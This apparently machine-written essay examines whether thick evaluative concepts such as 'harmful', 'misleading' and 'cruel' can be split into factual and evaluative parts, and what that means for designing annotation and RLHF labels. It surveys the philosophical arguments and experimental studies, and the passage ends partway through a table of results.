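# Thick evaluative concepts in data annotation: can factual and evaluative questions be separated?

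## What thick concepts are and why annotation questions are hard to sort

Data annotation means attaching labels to items such as comments, images or chatbot answers so that engineers can train and test software on them. Many of these labels, such as "helpful", "harmful", "biased" and "misleading", are words that people also use to praise and blame. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates a thing, and they dispute whether anyone can fully separate the description from the evaluation. People who build datasets face the same problem, mostly without the philosophical vocabulary. They have to decide whether "Is this answer harmful?" asks for a fact, a value judgment or both, because that affects whom they should ask and how they should handle disagreement among those people.

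Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to lose weight quickly and asks how to get through five days on water alone. The chatbot gives her a day-by-day plan and adds that she should stop if she feels faint. An annotator must mark the answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The label depends partly on facts: what five days without food do to a healthy adult and to someone who takes insulin, how many of the people who ask this take insulin, and how many would heed the warning. Even with these facts, the annotator needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. If the plan would put one user in ten thousand in hospital, medical evidence can't determine whether that is too many, given that adults may fast if they like and that a refusal might send them to a worse source.

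An annotator's threshold is the amount of risk she requires before choosing the label. Two annotators may both choose "harmful", one because she overestimates the danger of fasting and the other because she estimates it correctly but tolerates very little risk. The dataset records the same label for both. A fact sheet would change only the first annotator's answer, and it is not obvious that the second has made a mistake.

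### Descriptive, thin and thick concepts

A descriptive concept characterises something without ranking it as good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives square, gold, wombat and beer among its examples. A thin concept, such as good, bad, right or wrong, evaluates with little or no description. Someone who hears only that an act was wrong learns that the speaker condemns it, but almost nothing about what happened.

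Thick concepts both evaluate and describe. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max calls Jane courageous, which commends her and describes her as willing to face risk. Calling an act selfish normally implies that it is bad in some respect and that the agent put herself ahead of others to a significant degree, which is not true of many bad acts. Some thick concepts are not moral, such as gullible, which is about how people form beliefs, and banal, which is about art.

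The line between descriptive and evaluative is hard to draw. One proposal, which the Stanford entry takes from Frank Jackson, is to list the words that people would generally place on the "is" side of the is-ought contrast and call the rest evaluative. Even then, a word like "honest" is hard to place. Philosophers also disagree about what the line separates. On what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the strong distinction, evaluations express attitudes or instructions and cannot state facts. On the weak distinction, "descriptive" just means non-evaluative, and an evaluation may still be true or false. So an evaluative question can have a correct answer, at least on some views, and sorting annotation questions into "factual" and "evaluative" is not quite the same as sorting them by whether they have a correct answer.

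The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He adapted it from "thick description", a phrase for accounts of human behaviour that include its intentions and cultural meaning, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up. Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". They guide action because somebody often has a reason to do something when one of them applies. They are guided by the world because the facts can show that a speaker has misapplied them. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* illustrates this with infidelity. Accusing a man of it evaluates him, but the accuser has to withdraw the charge if it turns out that he broke no relevant agreement. On Williams's account, thin concepts such as "wrong" guide action but are not guided by the world.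 Moral realists, who believe that there are objective facts about value, disagree because they think the world also determines whether "wrong" applies.

R. M. Hare had drawn a similar line in *The Language of Morals* (1952), between primarily and secondarily evaluative words. His later explanation comes close to a usable test, based on which part of a word's use a speaker could change and still be understood. If free-market enthusiasts start to use "selfish" as a compliment, listeners will understand them. If they start to call generous acts selfish, listeners will think they have the word wrong. "Selfish" is therefore secondarily evaluative, because its description is harder to change than its evaluation. "Good" is primarily evaluative, because people who call torture good can be understood, whereas people who use "good" to condemn kindness just seem confused. Hare thought of description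 and evaluation as two meanings inside one word, which already assumes a position on separability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test can be restated in terms of two things speakers do, describing and evaluating, without assuming anything about the word's inner structure.

Samuel Scheffler, in a reply to Williams, suggested that thickness comes in degrees. He pointed to "just", "fair", "impartial" and "consent", which are more descriptive than "right" but less descriptive than "cruel". This seems relevant to annotation, where annotators are often asked to judge whether something is "fair" or "appropriate".

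At least one annotation team has borrowed the distinction between thick and thin concepts directly from philosophy. The guide for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) first has annotators look for six domains of moral concern, which it treats as thick morality. It then adds a separate thin morality label for moral language that evaluates without falling into any of the six. Annotators also report how uncertain they are, because the moral content a writer intended is often difficult to infer. This case is clearer than the fasting plan, because the annotators report which moral terms somebody else used and need not decide whether the writer was right.

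### Four words that annotators have to apply

People can dispute whether the main words used in AI annotation are thick, and the dispute differs from word to word. An answer is helpful, for example, when it brings a user closer to a goal, and an observer could check this without approving of the goal. But an annotator rating a flattering lie for helpfulness must decide whether an answer should count as helpful if it serves a passing wish but harms the user's real interests, and this looks like an evaluation.

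"Harmful" refers to damage to somebody's health, money, reputation or other interests, so one could treat it as a causal claim about an unpleasant subject. But before anyone can identify damage, someone has to judge which interests matter and how large a setback counts as damage.

"Biased" has a purely statistical sense, in which an estimator is biased if its average result differs from the true quantity. A statistician may choose a biased estimator on purpose without doing anything wrong. The word usually implies unfairness when it is applied to a news summary, and it is arguable whether this everyday use expresses one thick concept or whether the word has two separate meanings, one neutral and one accusatory.

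To call a text "misleading" is to say that it gives its audience false beliefs, an effect researchers can measure by asking people what they think before and after reading it. Whether the word is negative by its meaning, or only because people generally dislike being misled, is a separate question. Either way, the annotator has to decide how many readers must be misled, and about what, for the label to apply.

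By Hare's test, "misleading" seems to belong with "selfish", as a word whose description is firmer than its evaluation. A football coach can sensibly praise a striker's misleading run, but cannot sensibly call the run misleading if it could not have deceived anybody.

### How annotation works

Annotators are also called labellers, raters or crowdworkers. According to *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), they make categorical judgments about text, images or other data, which then serve as the "ground truth" for a machine-learning system. In a simple project, annotators get an item, a short list of permitted labels, and written guidelines on when to apply each label. Several annotators label the same item, and the project team keeps the label most of them chose. For example, an item labelled "harmful", "harmful" and "not harmful" enters the dataset as harmful. Engineers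 then train a classifier, a program that predicts the label for items no annotator has seen.

Smart and colleagues stress that this ground truth is a product of human consensus, and that the people who commission the labels put their own values into the instructions. In the fasting example, if the guidelines tell annotators to mark any fasting plan longer than three days as harmful, the annotators only have to count days, and they will agree almost perfectly. Whoever wrote the guidelines has already made the value judgment, and the annotators' high agreement doesn't show whether three days was the right limit.

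The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, use the result to build a reward model that can score any output, and adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring outputs. Annotators often rank outputs by choosing between two answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give "helpful" and "unbiased" as typical criteria.

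The step from choices to scores involves a small piece of mathematics. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If 70 percent of annotators prefer the first of two answers, and the pair is considered on its own, the best fit puts the first answer's score about 0.85 above the second's, since σ(0.85) is roughly 0.70. The gap is the same whether every annotator was trying to judge one truth and had a 70 percent chance of getting it right, or 70 percent of annotators wanted one thing and the rest, who understood the question perfectly well, wanted another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard training implicitly adopts the first reading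 and treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth. They add that many developers take a majority vote before training, which turns the 70 percent into a plain win for the first answer. Training with and without this step amounts to using two different voting rules, although developers seldom present it that way.

### Finding a truth or finding a compromise

Combining answers can serve two purposes. The first, epistemic aggregation, is to find a truth that does not depend on the answers. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer (2012) assumes that there is a correct outcome and that each vote is a noisy perception of it, then picks the outcome that would make the observed votes most likely. This approach suits questions such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. If three annotators judge independently and each is right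 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 78 percent of the time. With eleven such annotators, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the sole aim of this approach is a decision that is correct by an external standard, so it does not matter whether everyone had a say.

Preference aggregation means combining answers to represent, or fairly compromise between, what people want or value. There is no external standard for checking the result, so researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judge a procedure by whether it has properties that seem fair. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) recommends such properties for cases that lack an obvious ground truth. One is unanimity, which means that if every voter prefers a to b, the procedure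 should rank a above b. Such requirements still leave a wide choice of procedures. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count (points for each place in a voter's ranking) puts C first, an instant runoff puts A first, and a third respectable method puts B first. Adding more voters of the same kind would not show which winner is correct.

The purpose affects almost every practical decision. Suppose ten annotators split seven to three. If the question was factual and the annotators were competent, the three are probably wrong, and developers lose little by dropping their answers. If the question was what a community finds offensive, Coyne argues that developers should keep the percentages, because the spread of opinion is what they are trying to estimate. A factual question also requires annotators who know the subject, while a question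 about a community's views requires a representative sample or people who know those views well. High agreement between annotators is reassuring for a factual question, but there is no particular reason to expect it for a question about a community's views.

Coyne also describes two roles in which annotators do not supply evidence. They may stand in for the developers, in which case the right answer is whatever the developers would have said, or they may have some authority of their own to decide for the public, like a small legislature. An annotator who marks the fasting plan as harmful could be supplying evidence or acting in either of these roles, and the instruction "mark harmful answers" does not specify which.

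It seems developers must sort their questions into factual and evaluative ones before choosing a method for each type, but some questions are hard to sort. "Would most people here find this offensive?" is a factual question about other people's evaluations. A moral realist may think that "Is this cruel?" has a true answer and that more good judges would get closer to it. Some disagreement comes from neither ignorance nor conflicting values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording as a further source, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator had no preference before being asked, in which case combining more such answers would not reveal one.

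The more basic trouble is that a single answer can reflect both knowledge and values. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) argues that this is normal in voting, giving the example of a vote on stricter COVID-19 rules. The voters do not know how dangerous the virus is, and their preferences depend on the danger. A vote against the rules may therefore come from someone who thinks the virus is mild, or from someone who thinks it is serious and still prefers the status quo. The annotator's answer about the fasting plan likewise combines her estimate of the risk with her threshold.

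Coyne's main recommendation is to break annotation into separable dimensions and choose a method for each. For the fasting plan, doctors could estimate how many users would be harmed, and a cross-section of the public could judge how many harmed users would be too many. Whether "harmful" itself, or "biased" and "misleading", can be divided this way depends on whether a person can tell what the word applies to without already relying on the evaluation.

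## Philosophical arguments over whether description and evaluation can be separated

Separability is the view that a thick concept consists of a descriptive part and an evaluative part, which a careful enough thinker could tell apart. On a simple version, "selfish" means putting oneself well ahead of others, plus disapproval. Inseparability is the view that description and evaluation form a single whole in a thick concept, so nobody can state the description without drawing on the evaluation. Philosophers who hold this view often speak of entanglement. Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) defends a strong version. He thinks that "wicked" is as evaluative as "bad" and merely more specific, and that there is a large grey area between evaluative concepts and the rest. Most radically, he suggests that even "similar" and "relevant" may be evaluative.

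Coyne's plan to split annotation into separate dimensions works only if a word like "harmful" has parts that annotators can apply one at a time. If it has no such parts, annotators asked for the description alone would have no well-defined task.

Much of this debate grew out of another, over whether evaluations state facts. Non-cognitivists say evaluations only express attitudes or instructions, and cognitivists disagree. The most famous separabilists are non-cognitivists, but Kirchin points out that a cognitivist can also be a separabilist. An argument may therefore refute non-cognitivism without refuting separabilism.

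### Foot on "rude"

In the mid-twentieth century, R. M. Hare and Charles Stevenson held that a moral argument can always break down, even between people who agree on every fact. On Hare's account, the case against an act needs a factual premise, such as "this is stealing", and an evaluative one, such as "stealing is wrong". An opponent can accept the first and reject the second. In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) argued against this view with an example from etiquette.

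"Rude" expresses disapproval, and people use it to discourage behaviour, so it is evaluative by the non-cognitivists' own tests. But Foot observes that the word only fits behaviour that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Convention can make behaviour disrespectful, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, but pushing another man out of the way is disrespectful without any convention.

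Foot thinks nobody could accept that some behaviour causes this kind of offence (O) and deny that it is rude (R). If someone claimed to, we would ask what he does count as rude. If he answered "walking slowly up to a front door", we would conclude that he had lost the concept of rudeness, not that he had unusual views about manners. She compares him to a man who claims to be sitting on a pile of hay and gives as evidence that it has four wooden legs and a hard wooden back. If nobody can consistently assert O and deny R, then O entails R, and an evaluative conclusion follows from a non-evaluative premise.

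Foot allows that someone may reject the whole practice of calling things polite and rude, in which case there is no arguing with him about what is rude. But once he accepts the question "Is this rude?", he has to accept the evidence that goes with it. Evidence "is not a sort of medicine", she writes, so he can't reject it by saying that the offence left him unmoved.

The usual reply uses words whose values many people reject. Hare used an ethnic slur, and later writers prefer "lewd". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the parallel, we infer "x is lewd" from "x is an overt sexual display", and then infer "x is bad in a certain way". If both steps followed from the meanings of the words, anyone who admitted that a dance is an overt sexual display would have to condemn it, but people can plainly admit this without condemning the dance. At most they have to grant that it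 is "lewd" in a neutral sense, with quotation marks around the word, and the critics think the same is true of "rude".

This shows that people may refuse the word, but it is less clear that it shows "the dance is lewd" to be false. Somebody who hates the word "prune" can insist on "dried plum", but the fruit is still a prune. The Stanford entry and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy both cite Foot for this comparison, but she mentions prunes to argue that refusing "rude" is different, since the man who refuses "rude" is giving up a practice of praise and blame. She would presumably say that the objector in the "lewd" case has declined the question rather than answered "no". An annotator who must choose between "lewd" and "not lewd" cannot decline the question.

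Premise O may be the weaker point in Foot's case. Recognising a lack of respect requires knowing how much respect people are owed, which looks like a question about value. If it is, the premise was already evaluative. A defender could reply that O concerns only respect as the people present understand it, which an observer can find out by asking them.

### McDowell's outsider

Foot thought she had found a plain description that was enough for "rude", but John McDowell argued that for some evaluative concepts, no plain description fits exactly. His argument draws on a view of what a virtuous person knows. *Virtue and Reason* (1979) describes a kind person as someone reliably sensitive to what situations require of him. McDowell counts what this sensitivity reveals as knowledge, and contrasts the sensitivity with blind habit or instinct.

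The argument that concerns thick concepts comes from a paper of 1981, which Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes at length and reconstructs. McDowell never uses the phrase "thick concept" there. His opponents are non-cognitivists who divide competence with a value concept into two: a sensitivity to some feature of the world that is there whatever anybody values, and a tendency to take a certain attitude to it. He asks the reader to picture a fairly close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who observes how its members use the word. Reduced to its bones, the argument runs:

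1. If the concept splits into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that fits exactly the things the concept applies to, then an outsider could master the word through the description alone, without understanding its evaluative point.
2. No outsider could master the word in that way.
3. So the concept does not split in that way.

Mastering the word requires applying it correctly to new cases and noticing one's own mistakes, not just repeating the community's past verdicts. McDowell explicitly allows that an observer might predict how people use the word without sharing their admiration. The outsider in his argument has not even tried to make sense of that admiration. Bernard Williams, who adopted the argument, also thought that an insightful observer could anticipate a concept's use without holding its values, provided she grasped its point in imagination. Blomberg fairly objects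 that it is unclear how grasping a point in imagination differs from accepting it, if it must also be more than having a neutral description.

McDowell also argued that non-cognitivists who concede that no description matches the word have trouble explaining why the community's use of it counts as applying a concept rather than "a kind of sounding off". He thought most of them would be unwilling to accept this difficulty, because they want moral discussion to be rational.

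The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. One reason to accept it is that people do badly when they try to write the description. Hilary Putnam tried "causing deep suffering" for "cruel" and found it both too broad and too narrow. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately debauches a gifted young person so that their talent comes to nothing is very cruel, even if the victim feels no obvious pain.

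McDowell also drew on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* examines this part of his case. Roughly, the idea is that no record of how people have used a word determines by itself how to go on using it. Blomberg thinks this idea hurts McDowell's argument more than it helps, because if past use never determines how to go on, even an outsider who has found exactly the right description has no guarantee of mastering the word, and premise 1 fails too.

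Hare denied premise 2. He imagined being a cynic who recognises the qualities that others call kind but does not esteem them. He thought he could still easily predict that the others would call a new person with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg answers that Hare has assumed that the qualities are purely descriptive, which is what his opponents dispute. One might also ask which similarities matter. If only someone who sees the point of kindness would pick out the right ones, then Hare's cynic understands the point but doesn't care about it. This makes Kirchin's idea that "similar" can be an evaluative word seem less odd. Blomberg calls the dispute with Hare a stand-off between intuitions, but he puts the burden of proof on Hare, who has to defend a claim about every thick concept while his opponents need only one exception.

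### Descriptive equivalence and shapelessness

The argument is aimed directly at an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Descriptive Equivalence. It holds that, for every thick concept, somebody has or could acquire a purely non-evaluative description that applies to exactly the same things and can be understood on its own. If this is right, the evaluation makes no difference to what the concept applies to.

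Such a description need not be part of the word's meaning. People used the word "water" competently for centuries before chemists found out that water is H2O, and psychologists may one day discover a complicated property that all and only cruel acts share. McDowell has to exclude this possibility too, because the outsider could then learn that property and do without the evaluation. So the argument's real conclusion seems to be shapelessness, the stronger thesis that the things that fall under an evaluative concept have no real similarity, known or undiscovered, that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. A joke about a boy's stammer, a dog left in a hot car and a letter kept from a prisoner may all be cruel. If cruelty is shapeless, only somebody who understands what is bad about them can see them as one group.

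Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, but a successful predictor would not quite refute it. Blomberg reports an argument by Jonathan Dancy that connectionist models, which represent the mind as a neural network, show how a natural creature could master even a shapeless concept. If a classifier labels new comments "cruel" with great accuracy, we cannot tell from its accuracy whether it has found a hidden shape, fitted thousands of unrelated patterns, or absorbed from human writing something that amounts to the point of the word.

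None of this establishes inseparability unless separability implies Descriptive Equivalence, which it does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of dividing a thick concept. On the strong reductive view, the evaluative part is an attitude or a prescription and picks out nothing in the world, so the description alone must determine what the concept applies to. McDowell's argument is against this view. On the weak reductive view, the evaluative part can itself be true of some things and false of others, so it can help determine what the concept applies to. Suppose that "chaste" means something like "sexually restrained in a way that is morally good". The two parts are distinct, yet an outsider who has only "sexually restrained" will apply the word to the wrong people. Premise 2 is then true even though the concept is separable.

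McDowell's argument is about whether any neutral description matches a thick concept. It therefore counts equally against Hare and against a philosopher who thinks description and evaluation are fused but accepts that some neutral description happens to match the concept. For annotation, this question matters more than the official dispute over whether the two are fused, because a concept can have two parts and still be impossible to apply with only one of them.

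### How the separabilists fill in the parts

Several separabilists have proposed analyses on which the outsider fails, as McDowell says she must. Stephan Burton suggested that a thick term means "bad (or good) in a certain way, in virtue of some particular instance of" a description. Selfishness is then badness in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself first. The term's meaning does not specify which instances count. Someone who takes a benefit that could have gone to two other people may not be selfish, but she may be if it could have gone to seven. The difficulty is explaining what selects the right instances. If only a person who already understands "selfish" can select them, the analysis is circular.

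In Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's analysis, what a thick term applies to depends on evaluation. On their first pattern, calling a distribution "just" means that it is good and that it has certain properties, which the word's meaning doesn't specify, that make any distribution that has them good. From the descriptive part alone, a person knows only that the term applies to ways of sharing things out. To know which of these are just, she must also know which properties make a distribution good. An egalitarian and a libertarian can therefore use the word with the same meaning but apply it to opposite tax systems.

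Their second pattern is for words like "courageous". On this analysis, to call an act courageous is to say that it is good, that it involves accepting harm or a risk of harm to oneself for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, and that this is what makes it good. The judgment that the act as a whole is good is the global evaluation, and the judgment about which goals are worth the harm is an embedded evaluation, because it is part of the description. A person can make the embedded judgment, for example by having firm views on what is worth a broken leg, without having any concept of courage.

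Brent Kyle proposes that thick concepts are thin ones with a blank filled in, so that "kind" means roughly "good to someone as an end". He roughly defines "courageous" as "true to a good cause despite risk", but that definition also seems to fit many reckless acts.

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, agrees with McDowell that some concepts, such as "funny" and "gross", are shapeless, but he denies that this is a problem for his view. He says the things we find funny need not all belong to one kind for us to be consistent, as long as we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't point to any difference between them. An annotation team could adopt this standard without defining its label, by looking for pairs of similar items with different labels and asking the annotators what the difference was.

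Blackburn nevertheless expects most thick words, including "cruel" and "courageous", to have a descriptive shape. A word with a shape is easier to teach, and someone who urges others to be brave must be able to tell them what sort of thing to do. He also argues that critics need to be able to separate description from evaluation. When men call grown women "cute", he says, they are admiring an infantile, unthreatening manner. To object, a critic must be able to identify that manner and then ask whether it deserves admiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply for those who think description and evaluation are fused. They can agree that "cute" implies something general about an infantile appearance, but deny that anything of that general type makes it appropriate to admire an adult.

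### Väyrynen: evaluation in the use of words

Most of these philosophers, including McDowell's followers, assume that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. Pekka Väyrynen thinks instead that speakers convey the evaluation when they use the word, as part of the background they take for granted.

Part of his evidence comes from people who object to the ideal behind "chaste". They are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but they are equally reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" or to say "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". None of these last three sentences claims that Isolde is chaste. If approval were part of what the first sentence asserts, it should disappear from the others, as asserted content normally does. Instead it remains, as background assumptions do. People can also apparently set aside the evaluation that a word usually conveys. For example,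 someone can say that the carnival was fun but sadly not lewd, and that she hopes for better next year.

On this account, listeners infer the evaluation because everybody knows that most people who use "chaste" approve of chastity. The evaluation can then be separated from the description roughly as a background assumption can be separated from a statement, and thick concepts lose most of the philosophical importance that Foot, McDowell and Williams gave them. Even so, Väyrynen thinks a fixed, neutral definition is seldom available, because many thick words depend on context. How offensive a remark must be to count as "rude", for example, varies with the occasion.

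His opponents explain the same evidence differently. Kyle suggests that people who reject the ideal of chastity believe that nothing is chaste, since nothing is good in that way, and avoid the question because asking it implies that the answer might be yes. Another worry is that if people could object to "good" as they object to "chaste", and "good" then behaved the same way, the argument would suggest that even "good" is not evaluative in meaning, which is hard to believe. Experiments can partly settle whether ordinary speakers can cancel the evaluation.

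### Putnam against the dichotomy, and Nagel's two kinds of value judgment

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Putnam accepted that distinguishing factual judgments from evaluative ones is useful in many contexts. He objected to treating the distinction as a dichotomy, which is supposed to place every judgment on one side or the other and show that value judgments are beyond rational argument. He compared the fact/value distinction to the one between judgments that belong to chemistry and judgments that do not, which is real but has no very deep consequences.

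The first of Putnam's two main arguments is about thick words. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, while a historian who writes that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions is explaining why the rebellions happened. Putnam thought neither had to use the word in a special sense.

The second argument is about science and does not depend on thick moral words. Scientists choose between theories by judging how coherent, simple and plausible they are. Putnam called these epistemic values, because they concern what people ought to believe. His favourite example was the choice between Einstein's theory of gravitation and a rival by Alfred North Whitehead. As Putnam tells it, physicists chose Einstein's theory some fifty years before anybody thought of an observation that could decide between the two, so they must have relied on such values. An obvious reply is that simplicity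 and coherence are just reliable signs of truth, and not values in any interesting sense. Putnam answered that nobody can check this independently, because anyone testing whether simple theories tend to be true has to use the same standards to decide which theories are true.

This second argument applies to every question an annotator might face, including the medical ones about a five-day fast. Doctors who estimate how many people the fast would put in hospital have to judge which studies are credible, so a factual question can't be defined as one that people answer without using values. But people usually share these values even when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A project manager may therefore reasonably go on treating the factual and evaluative questions separately, which requires only Putnam's modest distinction. People do sometimes differ in the values they use to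 judge evidence, for example when two fact-checkers disagree about how much weight to give a single unreplicated study.

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel offered a way to separate description from evaluation. He distinguished characterizing value judgments, which estimate how far something has a certain feature or meets a certain standard, from appraising value judgments, which approve or disapprove. A physiologist who judges that an animal is anaemic compares its blood with a standard for healthy blood. This characterizing judgment leaves open whether anaemia is bad, even if the physiologist thinks it is. Nagel admitted that people who call an act "cruel" or "deceitful" normally make both judgments at once, but he saw no reason to think the two were indistinguishable in principle.

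The guideline that marks any fasting plan longer than three days as harmful fits Nagel's scheme well. An annotator may think the limit is far too cautious and still apply it correctly. Her labels are characterizing judgments, and the appraisal happened earlier, when somebody chose the limit.

Putnam and McDowell would say that anaemia is too easy a case, because haematologists have a blood count and moralists have no equivalent for cruelty. But people also apply standards that nobody can reduce to a measurement. A judge can apply a law she thinks foolish by working out what the legislators were trying to achieve. She resembles Williams's insightful observer, to whom McDowell does not object. So Nagel and McDowell can both accept that a person may apply a standard without endorsing it. But McDowell denies, for at least some concepts, that a person could apply the standard without understanding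 why anyone would care about it.

### Running "misleading" through the argument

Suppose a post states that 90 percent of last month's flu patients at a county hospital had been vaccinated against flu. The figure is correct, but 95 percent of the county's residents had been vaccinated, so vaccinated people were hospitalized at slightly less than half the rate of unvaccinated people. Most readers conclude from the post that the vaccine is useless, and nearly everyone would call the post misleading.

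An outsider who has no idea why anybody minds being misled can classify the flu post correctly if we tell her that a text is misleading when at least 30 percent of its readers acquire a false belief from it. She can apply this description using a survey, without relying on any values.

An annotator is trying to apply the word "misleading" as a group of other people would. She marks a text that says a bridge is two kilometres long, because the bridge is 1,960 metres long and almost every reader now has a false belief. The others would not mark it. She also marks a careful article about vaccine side effects, because a third of its readers stopped after the first paragraph and misunderstood it. The others blame the readers. She does not mark a fraudster's clumsy message, because only 2 percent of recipients believe it, but the others object that those 2 percent will lose their savings.

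Her teachers can repair the description by adding that the false belief must be about something that matters, that the readers must have taken reasonable care, and that a smaller percentage is enough when the possible loss is serious. These repairs work, but they rely on "matters", "reasonable" and "serious", and she can't apply those words without some of the understanding she was supposed to do without. So McDowell's second premise looks plausible for "misleading", but it is not proved. Hare could say that the teachers gave up too early, and that a much longer description, with a percentage for every topic and every amount of money, would eventually match the word. Nobody has written such a description or shown that it can't exist.

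Elstein and Hurka distinguish embedded from global evaluation. "Matters" and "reasonable care" are embedded evaluations, which help determine which texts are misleading but do not condemn them. A speaker can drop the global condemnation and keep the rest, as a football coach does when he praises a striker's misleading run. On this reading, which seems the most natural one for "misleading", people can separate the word from blame fairly easily, but they still can't apply it without judging what is important.

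A guideline writer with a deadline will usually settle these questions by stipulation. She will state that the false belief must concern health, elections or money, and that a panel of 100 adults will decide whether enough readers are misled. The outsider can then apply the label by making what Nagel calls characterizing judgments. But "misleading" as the guidelines define it may no longer cover the same things as the ordinary word. A post that sends volunteers to search for a missing child in the wrong valley is misleading by anyone's standards, even though it does not concern health, elections or money. Annotators following the guidelines would label it "not misleading", and later users of the dataset would probably take that label in its ordinary sense.

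### What each position predicts for annotators

These positions lead to different expectations about whether people who don't share, or don't understand, the values behind a label could learn it from written guidelines, and about whether feature labels could replace verdict labels. A feature label records whether a stated feature is present, such as whether the flu post leaves out the county's vaccination rate. A verdict label records directly whether the post is misleading.

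If Hare is right that every thick concept has a matching description, outsiders could learn to apply any label from guidelines that contain no evaluative words, and they should make fewer mistakes on new items as the guidelines improve. A fixed rule for combining feature labels could then replace the verdicts. Where the rule's result differed from a verdict, the designers would have missed a feature or put a wrong number in the rule.

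McDowell's argument suggests that improvement would stall, because unfamiliar kinds of items, like the post about the missing child, would keep arriving and the old guidelines would not show how to label them. Explaining the purpose of the label should then help annotators more than lengthening the list of features, and feature labels could support a verdict but not replace it. The argument excludes only people who have not understood what the label is for, so it allows that people from another culture, or with different politics, could learn it.

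Burton's analysis and Elstein and Hurka's suggest that guidelines can teach annotators the general area a word covers, but that two groups with different values should mostly agree about the plain features and disagree about the verdict. Feature labels could replace verdicts if at least one feature was openly evaluative, such as "Is the false belief about something important?" The designers would then have to decide whose answer should count.

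If Väyrynen is right, annotators who object to the values behind a term should be uncomfortable with it whether they answer yes or no, since even the question "Is this chaste?" conveys approval. Neutral wording should make them more comfortable without greatly changing which items they select, as long as the guidelines also specify the context. For words like "chaste" and "lewd", Foot's remark about people who reject the whole practice suggests letting annotators decline the question. If Putnam is right, feature labels will still depend on some values, such as standards of good evidence, so replacing verdicts with features may reduce disagreement about values but will not eliminate it.

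To test which of these expectations is correct, a project's designers would have to fix the list of features first and then try it on kinds of text they had not had in mind, because Hare and McDowell disagree about new cases. It would prove little if the feature labels reproduced the verdicts on the items used to write the guidelines, since some list of features will fit any finite set of verdicts. A mismatch on new text could mean that the list is incomplete, as Hare would suspect, or that no list is possible, as McDowell would. One failed list cannot settle this, but a series of lists that each failed on the next new kind of text would begin to favour McDowell.

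## Experiments and text studies on how people use evaluative words

Philosophers who disagree about thick concepts often appeal to what competent speakers would say. Hare thought people would understand "selfish" as a compliment, and Väyrynen thinks someone can sensibly regret that a carnival wasn't lewd. For decades philosophers relied on their own intuitions about such sentences. Since about 2020, a group at the University of Zurich has asked hundreds of native English speakers about similar sentences.

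The group's main tool is the cancellability test, which comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Someone who says "There is the door" may be hinting that a visitor should leave, but she can add, without contradicting herself, that she is not asking him to go. Grice called such a hint a conversational implicature. Someone who calls Tom a bachelor and adds that she is not saying he is unmarried does contradict herself, because "bachelor" entails being unmarried. To test a thick word, researchers show participants a speaker who applies it and then denies the evaluation, as in "Tom is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Tom", and ask how much she contradicts herself. If participants see no contradiction, the disapproval is only a conversational implicature.

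### Taking back "rude" and "friendly"

The first such study, *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter 2020), divided 205 people into four groups. One group judged sentences with positive thick words, such as "honest" and "generous", and another judged sentences with negative ones, such as "cruel" and "egoistic". The other two judged sentences denying ordinary hints and ordinary entailments. Participants rated the sentences from 1 (definitely no contradiction) to 9 (definitely a contradiction). Denied entailments averaged 7.17 and denied hints 3.74. Thick words averaged 6.49 overall, but negative ones averaged 7.17 and positive ones 5.81.

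In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) repeated the test on a larger scale. They recruited 868 people, taught them what a contradiction is, and dropped 89 who failed the training. They used six pairs of opposites of similar strength, such as "cowardly" and "courageous", and applied them to either a person's action or her character.

| What the speaker denied | Average rating (1–9) |
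|---|---|
| An entailment (a couch is a piece of furniture) | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative word, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a negative word, about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive word, about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a positive word, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| A hint that hardly depends on context ("some" suggests "not all") | 3.04 |
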